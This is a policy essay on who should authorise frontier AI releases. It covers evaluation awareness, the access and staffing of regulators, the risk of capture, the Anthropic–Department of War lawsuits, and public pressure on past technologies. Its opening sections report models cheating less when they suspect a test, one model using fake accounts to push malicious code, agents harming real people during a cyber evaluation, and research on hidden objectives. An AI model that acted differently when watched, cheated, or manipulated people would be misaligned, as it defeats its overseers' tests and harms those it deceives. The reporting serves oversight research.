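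The 96 per cent figure measures suspicion of being tested, and a suspicious model may still behave normally. Anthropic's own audit examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice. It found them in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. A decision-maker needs to know whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little indication of either.

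Other researchers have tried to measure the effect, with mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so test results can understate how well a model behaves in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its score, but telling it what the test measured did, and true and false descriptions moved the score in opposite directions.

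*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes adding one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57 to 53. Peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days. The finding is compatible with the OpenAI result, because the added line hinted at what the test was measuring. If the finding holds up, a regulator that relied on an obvious test could have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

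In one AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they were aware of being tested.

Researchers could check this by giving old and new models the same tasks with the signs of a test removed, or by suppressing the internal activity that represents being tested. If the newer models still behaved better, training would be the more likely explanation. Records of real use would be even better evidence, but the developer holds them, so there is good reason to let a reviewer see a sample with users' identities removed.

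These limits would remain if a different body made the decision, because a minister, a judge and a member of a citizens' assembly would all depend on much the same test results. They would differ in how well they could spot a bad test and in whether they could order another.

### Staff and access

| Body | What it can see | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own models, training data and usage records, but not its rivals' | Part of a workforce of thousands |
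| US executive | Classified intelligence, and models that developers agree to share | CAISI has a budget of $15 million; the NSA's staffing is classified |
| UK AISI | Models that developers agree to share | More than 30 technical staff, in an undated and probably old figure |
| European AI Office | Documents and models that it can demand by law | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them on other work |
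| Private evaluators | Whatever access they can negotiate | Small teams |
| US Congress | Witnesses and documents it can summon | No office that tests models |
| Citizens' assembly | Whatever experts and officials present | None of its own |

CAISI, the federal testing body, has little money for the work that Congress may give it. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $15 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing power. Congress has even less expertise of its own. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions. A few members know the field well, such as Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, but they are too few to advise all 535 members.

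AISI has shown that a public body can test models at a fair pace. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it studied more than 30 frontier systems. AISI began testing in November 2023 and published the results in December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), which works out to about one new system every 25 days. That is close to the pace a licensing body would need for the leading developers' main models. However, AISI did not have to decide whether any of the systems was safe to release, and a study that informs policy can be less thorough than one that has to hold up in court.

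AISI can also lose testing capacity suddenly. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. It reported the incident in August and could not resume most testing until around the start of October, after it had restricted the agents' internet access and added live monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. If British law had required AISI to complete those tests first, OpenAI would have had to wait for AISI to add these safeguards. A deadline after which developers could release anyway would have allowed the release without the tests.

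A regulator's access to a model may matter as much as its staff. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, failed. A regulator with excellent staff could fail in the same way if the law gave it no more access than a customer has.

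The government has some information that developers lack, including intelligence about who is trying to misuse their models. But Khan argues that it lacks the access, methods and talent to use this information in tests, and that usable clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist. Sexton expects private verifiers to have more trouble than an agency in obtaining classified information. If a laboratory cannot see the intelligence and an agency cannot see the training data, a review split between them could miss a danger obvious to someone with both.

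Legislators and judges can check experts without having the same expertise. Caputo explains that under American administrative law, Congress has to give an agency a clear principle to follow, and the agency has to hear from the people affected and give its real reasons. A court can strike down a decision that ignored much of the evidence, even if the judges lacked the expertise to make that decision themselves.

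An experiment could help answer whether developers' superior knowledge justifies leaving the decision with them. An independent scientist could plant known flaws in several test models and give the models to a developer's safety team, CAISI and a private evaluator, with the same time limit but different levels of access. If CAISI found as many flaws as the developer when given the same access, the remedy would be a law granting that access. If it still found far fewer, a regulator with the power to block releases would first need better staff.

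## Which decision-maker is hardest to abuse or capture

A body with excellent testers and full access to a model can still misuse its power over the release. Officials might hold a model back to punish a critic, or approve one to please a donor. Their decisions may also drift towards what the companies want without anyone breaking a rule, which is how regulatory capture usually happens.

The executive is the easiest to abuse, because a few people can act quickly and in private. A regulator that has to publish its criteria and defend its decisions in court is probably the hardest to abuse in a single case, though the industry can capture it slowly. Companies can persuade a legislature to do nothing more easily than they can persuade it to treat one of them unfairly. In a referendum, it is hard to bribe enough voters to change the result but fairly easy to mislead them.

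A developer that decides for itself already has a financial interest in the decision, so nobody has to capture it. It can also favour some companies over others. Anthropic chose who joined Project Glasswing, and a software company it left out had less time to find flaws in its own products.

### Favouritism and secret conditions

The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical abuses. An administration could give only one party early access to a model before an election, or a president could restrict one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. The think tank accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the framework for choosing early users is unpublished, so outsiders would struggle to detect either abuse.

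An official can also demand something unrelated to safety in return for approval. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, although the export statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. That deal became public, but a demand that a model answer political questions differently might stay secret, and a developer waiting to launch would have good reason to agree quietly.

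### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The best-documented accusation of retaliation against an AI company comes from a dispute about military contracts. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

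The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March under two procurement laws, from 2010 and 2018.

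The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that wanted a say over lawful military operations. In a four-page risk memorandum, it said that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations, had questioned the use of Claude during one, and had become hostile in the press. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, likewise stresses the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over how the military uses an essential product.

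Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its public stance. The two restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing, because once the department was running the model, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### Two courts, two answers

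Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, finding that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair process and broken the 2010 law. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

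Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no basis for treating Anthropic as an adversary. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. Under that reading, a supplier that openly enforces its contract could count as a risk.

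Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat.

The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. As reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without reprisal, and that the department acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin replied in effect that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. Since that statement both refused the term and criticized the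 department, the timing doesn't show which of the two the department was punishing.

Lin had better evidence than the timing. Emil Michael, who wrote the risk memorandum, was also negotiating the contract, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". It is hard to see why the department would want a deal with a company it expected to sabotage its systems. The refusal of a contract term explains why the department would buy from someone else, but not why a contractor would have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

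The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, the exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain, and the government's case for that measure is stronger. The court noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin described one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial model, and said Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

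The California ruling was still in effect after the appeals decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to the rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

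Outsiders can't rule out that the June export controls on Anthropic's models were retaliation too, because the officials who imposed them belonged to the same administration and gave no public reasons. None of this proves that they were. Other developers also know how much a public argument with the government could hurt them.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Capturing a regulator usually takes longer and requires no ill will. Regulators depend on the industry for expertise, staff and sometimes money, and their staff may hope to work in the industry later.

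The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it could not otherwise afford enough engineers who understand each new aircraft. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this programme, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. MCAS contributed to both crashes, in 2018 and 2019. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own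 technical experts.

Officials also moved between the agency and the industry. Ali Bahrami ran the FAA office that certified large aircraft, left in 2013 for a trade association that favoured more delegation, and returned in 2017 to lead the agency's safety work. A person who has spent years on both sides may come to see the industry's view as common sense, though Bahrami's moves don't show that he did anyone a favour.

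Congress made the problem worse in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, by passing a law Boeing had lobbied for that made it harder for the FAA to take back work it had delegated. In 2020 Congress partly reversed this by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and by creating penalties for managers who interfere with them.

An AI regulator would be even more exposed to capture. Developers pay far more than governments do, and their staff understand models that an agency may see for only a month. The agency could let developers run most of the tests but run some itself, without announcing in advance which ones. It could also make its reviewers wait, say, two years before joining a company they had reviewed, though fewer experts would then apply.

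### Lobbying and election spending

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, a total that covers all its business, not just AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025, more than eight times the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

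It is hard to tell how much this spending affects elections. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, and Bores lost. But candidates lose for many reasons, and groups on the other side of the AI debate spent money to support Bores. Some of the advertisements attacked Bores's past job at the data company Palantir and its work for the immigration authorities, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules. Other legislators may still decide that it is safer to avoid the subject.

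The evidence that donors get access is better. For the experiment in Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group described the attendees as donors instead of only as constituents, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often.

A company that wants no new rules has a further advantage, because it can win by stopping a bill at any stage. Using Congress to attack a competitor is harder, because a majority in both chambers must support the attack in public, and the Constitution forbids Congress from punishing a named person or company without a trial.

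### Money and misleading claims in ballot campaigns

In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. Opponents spent about $20 million, and the measure passed with 59 per cent of the vote. It also required a seven-eighths vote in each chamber of the legislature to amend it. A developer that won a similar vote on AI could keep the legislature from changing the rules for years.

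Money can also defeat a popular measure. In 2012 more than 60 per cent of Californians told pollsters they supported Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. Food and seed companies then spent about $46 million against it, roughly five times what supporters spent, and it lost narrowly. Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups were better at blocking ballot measures than at passing them. Thomas Stratmann later found that spending in favour of a measure works too.

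Misleading claims can spread widely before a vote. During Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the Leave campaign said that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week. The official statistics watchdog called the figure misleading because it ignored the money that came back. In an Ipsos MORI poll shortly before the vote, 47 per cent still believed it. The poll does not show that the claim changed the result. Voters would find a claim about what an AI model can do much harder to check.

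Voters can partly protect themselves if they know who is paying. Arthur Lupia surveyed Californians in 1988 after they had voted on five competing car insurance measures. He reported in *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994) that poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed ones. The industry spent tens of millions of dollars and still lost. If developers disagreed about an AI measure, though, knowing their positions would help voters less.

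### Laboratories that ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics like Sacks suspect that a leading laboratory exaggerates the danger so that the government will impose costs only the largest companies can pay.

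Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's AI safety law. That is a good answer for start-ups, but a less convincing one for a competitor just above the threshold or an open-weights developer that cannot control what users do with its model. But companies that oppose regulation have an equally obvious financial interest, and some are spending far more on elections.

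A self-interested company can also support a good law. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, backed the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to take customers from the leading brand. Many public health groups also wanted the law.

Reading the details of a laboratory's proposal is therefore more useful than guessing the laboratory's motives. Anthropic suggests that an agency should not act on its own assessment of risk, and OpenAI's plan would let developers go ahead whenever the government misses a deadline. Each clause would protect the company that proposed it. A legislature could adopt the testing requirements in both plans and leave those clauses out.

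### What each safeguard prevents

Disclosure makes favouritism and secret conditions harder. If officials had to publish the list of early users and the criteria for choosing them, it would be obvious before the election if one party's committee had been left out. But disclosure does little to stop officials who are willing to act openly. For example, Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic on social media.

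Requiring officials to give written reasons before they act makes it harder for them to invent a justification afterwards. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's risk memorandum was dated the following Monday. The reasons then changed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael said on 17 March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from updates. The 2010 law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six committees identical letters that discussed none. Lin would have had much less to compare without these requirements.

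An expiry date stops an emergency measure from outlasting the emergency. The designation under the 2010 law had no expiry date. But expiry dates work badly if renewal is automatic. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Renewal should require fresh evidence, and preferably agreement from someone who did not make the original decision.

Judicial review can overturn a decision that is illegal or rests on an invented reason, but it is slow. Lin took 17 days to suspend the measures and more than five months to give a final ruling, by which time a new model could be out of date. The June export controls lasted only 18 days. A developer therefore needs a court that can rule provisionally within days. Courts are also less useful against a corrupt approval, because the developer won't sue and few outsiders could prove they have enough at stake to sue.

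### National security claims in court

American courts usually defer to the executive on national security, but they are more willing to review its procedures than its assessment of a threat. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but it did not question the president's view of the danger.

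Judges sometimes reject the assessment itself. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, finding the evidence too thin. That evidence included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. The Pentagon soon took Xiaomi off the list.

The Anthropic cases show how much can depend on the judges. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during a war. According to CCIA, the court said in September that national security assessments called for "more deference". Lin also accepted that the government was owed deference, but held that deference could not make up for the lack of any real reason to expect sabotage. Some conservatives agreed with her. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the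 Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses. Thayer thinks Lin reached the wrong result, but accepts that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review.

A developer fighting an export order would have less protection than Anthropic had in California. The 2018 export statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for court review of agency actions. A company would therefore have to show that officials had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, because showing that the order was arbitrary would not be enough. If Congress wants courts to check decisions about releases, it should remove that exemption for AI models or give the executive a different power that courts can review.

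### Records that would reveal abuse

| Body | Possible abuse | Records that would help to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ignoring a danger to meet a launch date | Test results, objections from safety staff, and who overruled them |
| Executive | Punishing a critic or helping an ally | Dated risk assessments, all conditions, contacts with the developer and its rivals, and early users accepted or refused |
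| Regulator | Adopting the industry's view | Experts' findings before managers edited them, sources of funding, and staff's previous and later employers |
| Legislature | Protecting a donor | Drafts of amendments and who supplied them, lobbying contacts and donations |
| Public vote | Misleading voters | Who wrote the question and who paid for each advertisement |

The most useful evidence of bias would be a comparison with a similar model from another company. If two models did equally well on the same tests and officials held back only the one whose developer had criticised them, they would need to justify the difference. But developers release too few frontier models for statistics alone to prove bias, so in practice the dates and drafts of the risk assessment matter more. The assessment is much more credible if its author finished it before the decision and was not negotiating with the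 company.

Some of these records would have to be secret at first. A judge or an inspector general (a government department's internal watchdog) can read classified evidence in private. The judge is the safer choice because a president can dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025. Much of the secrecy could end once the software flaws concerned were fixed.

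## How public alarm and enthusiasm moved governments on earlier technologies

Voters put open pressure on officials when they fear a technology or are impatient to have it, whereas lobbyists and donors mostly exert influence out of public view. Governments have responded to public pressure by banning some technologies and hurrying others, sometimes against their own earlier decisions. Political scientists and economists have described several ways this happens.

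### Electoral threat and salience

Politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to follow public opinion long before an election. Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, call this "rational anticipation" and distinguish it from voters changing policy by electing a new government. They found that the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court all responded to shifts in American opinion, though to different degrees and in different ways.

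Anticipation should matter most on issues with high salience, meaning those voters most want their government to deal with. Few people change their vote over a subject they never think about, so a minister can usually ignore their views on it.

There is good evidence that public concern about an issue is not enough to change policy. *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* (Grossmann 2014) drew on 268 scholarly histories, which identified 790 significant changes in US domestic policy since 1945. For half of them, no historian credited public opinion, elections, media coverage or outside events. Policy was also no more likely to change when Americans considered an issue the country's most important problem. After a gunman murdered 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, gun control bills had overwhelming public support, but little became law. *Democracy's Denominator* likewise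 found little or no relationship between public opinion and policy across a broad range of national issues from 1947 to 2000.

These findings are compatible with those of Stimson and colleagues, who measured whether policy as a whole moved in a liberal or conservative direction. Opinion can affect that direction while having little effect on most individual decisions. To act on a single issue, politicians still have to agree on a specific proposal, and Grossmann thinks such compromises matter more than public attention.

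### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to a problem tends to pass through five stages. At first, experts may be worried about the problem, but most people pay no attention. Then some event alarms the public, which also becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost, and then their interest gradually declines. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes set up to deal with it may survive. A government that legislates during the alarm is therefore acting before most voters have thought about the cost.

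Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the height of public concern. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was markedly higher after the peak than before it, by an average of 66 per cent. Institutions created during a brief alarm can apparently last for decades.

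### Availability cascades

Public alarm can also grow without new evidence. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid story about a poisoned town makes poisoned towns seem common. Some people who hear the story know little about the subject and reasonably trust those who seem to know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they fear disapproval. Each retelling makes the story easier to recall, so the belief spreads further.

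Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately set off a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They can work for campaign groups, companies or governments, and they often give carefully selected information to a few journalists. An entrepreneur may well be right about the danger, and if everyone who worries about a serious risk is treated as a fanatic, someone has to raise it publicly.

Governments can struggle to judge public opinion because what people say in public may differ from what they think. Kuran and Sunstein point out that if 80 per cent of Americans say they support a huge programme to clean up a waste site, the programme still might not please a majority. They therefore recommend anonymous polls, though these cannot correct false beliefs that respondents sincerely hold.

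### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that demand for government policy works in the same way. If P* is the amount of policy the public would like and P is the amount it has, then the demand for more, R, is the difference between them:

R = P* − P

Suppose the public would like 100 units of drug regulation and has 60. Demand for more is 40. If a new law raises the total to 90, demand falls to 10, although nobody has changed their mind. If the law raises it to 120, demand becomes −20, meaning the public wants less regulation. An accident can also raise demand by increasing the amount of regulation the public would like.

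Wlezien tested the model on US surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and five social programmes. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", and compared changes in this figure with changes in the money Congress provided between 1977 and 1991. When Congress provided more, public demand for more spending fell, both for defence and across the social programmes taken together. The model depends on voters noticing what the government has done, so it should work less well for obscure policies.

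Wlezien's and Downs's models both predict that public demand for action will fall after a government acts. In Wlezien's model this happens because voters are satisfied, and in Downs's because they are bored or put off by the cost. If the government later weakened the law, satisfied voters would demand action again, but bored ones might not notice. A fall in concern after a law passes is therefore poor evidence that the public no longer wants the law.

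### Showing that opinion caused a decision

A government can do what the public wants for reasons of its own. To show that public opinion caused a decision the government would otherwise have avoided, one would want evidence of three things:

1. The government had previously committed itself to a contrary course.
2. Opinion changed before the decision.
3. No new technical evidence was sufficient to justify the decision.

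The third condition is the hardest to establish, because experts usually learn something too from an accident that frightens the public. Comparison with other countries that had the same evidence but different public opinion helps. The test does not show whether the decision was wise.

Four decisions between 1962 and 2011 illustrate how the test works, but the government acted in all four, so they cannot show how often pressure succeeds.

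### Germany after Fukushima

In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years (PRI, 2011). On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. By 15 March, Merkel had announced a three-month moratorium and the immediate closure of the oldest plants.

Twelve days later Baden-Württemberg, a state with four working nuclear plants, held an election. The anti-nuclear Greens doubled their share of the vote to about 24 per cent, and Merkel's Christian Democrats lost control of a government they had led since 1953, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*. On 30 June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79, with eight abstentions, to close the eight oldest reactors at once and the rest by 2022. The Left, the only party to oppose the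 bill, wanted a faster exit, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*.

Merkel's coalition seems unlikely to have restored Germany's nuclear phaseout so soon without the Fukushima accident, since it had undone the 2001 phaseout decision only months earlier. Sigmar Gabriel, who led the Social Democrats, said that the government was merely reverting to that decision, according to The Local's *Parliament backs nuclear energy phaseout*.

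*Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2017) found that voters became more sceptical of nuclear power after Fukushima, especially supporters of the governing parties. Polls in 2011 showed nine in ten Germans in favour of a phase-out, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation. The moratorium came too quickly to be a response to polls, so Merkel was probably anticipating the change in opinion. By the June vote, politicians had polls and an election result to respond to.

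The technical evidence is more disputed. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission checked all 17 of the country's reactors and reported on 17 May. It found that the events that could cause a tsunami like Japan's were practically ruled out in Germany, and that German plants had more robust electricity supplies than Fukushima, according to Bundesumweltministerium's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*. Umweltbundesamt's *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt* adds that the report made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest reactors permanently. OSW, a Polish research institute, read the report less favourably. According to its *Raport komisji eksperckiej ds. bezpieczeństwa reaktorów* (2011), none of the 17 reactors passed the tests, and three of the oldest did worst. Even on that reading, the government could have closed the worst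 reactors and improved the others.

Merkel gave a different reason, telling parliament in June that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear power because even a country as technologically advanced as Japan could not control the risks. This is a judgement about how far to trust engineers' estimates of rare accidents, and a person could reasonably make it without learning anything new about German reactors. But the governments of Belgium and France saw the same accident and reacted only slightly, as van Hoeve observes in *After the Fukushima Dust Settled*. Public opinion therefore probably did cause the German reversal.

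Germany's nuclear phase-out seems to have done considerable harm. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that it cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, because power stations burned more fossil fuel to replace the lost electricity. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), had put the cost at about $12 billion a year, including the cost of 1,100 additional deaths. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the phase-out could look worthwhile only to a government that greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident would be.

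Meyer and Schoen found that the reversal could save Merkel's coalition from losing votes but did not win it new ones. Germany's last reactor closed in April 2023, just as public opinion was starting to turn in favour of nuclear power. The thermostatic model predicts roughly this shift, but the loss of Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine explains it at least as well.

### The European halt on genetically modified crops

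The European Community set up a procedure for approving genetically modified (GM) crops in 1990. Between 1994 and 1998 it approved nine varieties, according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*. Approvals then stopped, although no law required it. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until there were rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved Bt-11 sweet maize.

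European surveys recorded falling support for GM food between 1996 and 1999. People had some reason to distrust official assurances about food. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected humans, after telling the public for years that beef was safe. GMWatch's *FACT FILE ON GM CROPS* mentions polls that put opposition to GM products slightly above 70 per cent, but doesn't date them, so they are better evidence of how strong opposition was than of when it arose.

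In May 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that pollen from an insect-resistant maize killed monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory. This was a good reason to study that maize in the field, but hardly a reason to stop approving any GM crops. Studies published two years later found that the danger to monarchs was negligible.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The European Communities denied that any moratorium existed, but a WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that one had existed since June 1999 and had caused "undue delays", according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. According to IISD, a think tank that follows environmental negotiations, the delays affected 24 products, and countries that had banned crops already approved for Europe had not provided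 enough scientific evidence of a risk.

The panel ruled narrowly and did not decide whether GM crops were safe. Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stresses that the panel dismissed the other complaints against the general moratorium and did not rule out that some moratoria could be justified.

Public opinion probably caused this halt too, but the evidence is weaker than for Germany, because the earlier approvals were a less definite commitment than Merkel's extension and some of the five governments had long been wary of GM crops. The halt also shows how much the default rule matters. A new crop could not be sold without approval, so governments could give in to pressure by failing to decide, and no minister had to defend a ban in a vote.

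Estimates of the damage from the EU's halt on GM crops are poor. US industry groups said it had cost American exporters about $300 million a year since 1998, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The groups had an interest in a high figure, and farmers elsewhere presumably made some of the lost sales. The halt probably prevented little illness, since a 2016 review by the US National Academies found no evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

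The governments used the time to write the labelling and tracing rules they had asked for. The thermostatic model of public opinion predicts that people would then want fewer restrictions. Yet *Contested Frames*, by Lieberman and Zito, found that GM foods were still not readily available in Europe four years after the WTO ruling. Even where the law allowed shops to sell them, shops had to consider how their customers would react.

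### AIDS drugs

Public pressure can also speed up a technology. By 1988 AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans, and the FDA had approved only one drug against the virus, AZT. On 11 October that year, about 1,500 activists protested at the agency's headquarters in Maryland, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. ACT UP, the group behind the protest, wanted a shorter approval process once a drug had proved safe and theoretically effective, and an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo. It denied that it wanted weaker standards. "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker," it said, as quoted in WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025).

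Days later the FDA announced a faster procedure for approving drugs against life-threatening diseases. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* reported that the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force shared the goal but disliked the method. The group feared the FDA would have little control over a drug once it was on the market, and wanted the agency to expand a 1987 programme that gave some patients drugs still in testing. Activists also designed a "parallel track", which let patients who could not join a trial take an experimental drug while the trial continued. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which let a company sell a drug that improved an indirect measure, such as a patient's immune cell count, if the company promised to prove the actual benefit later.

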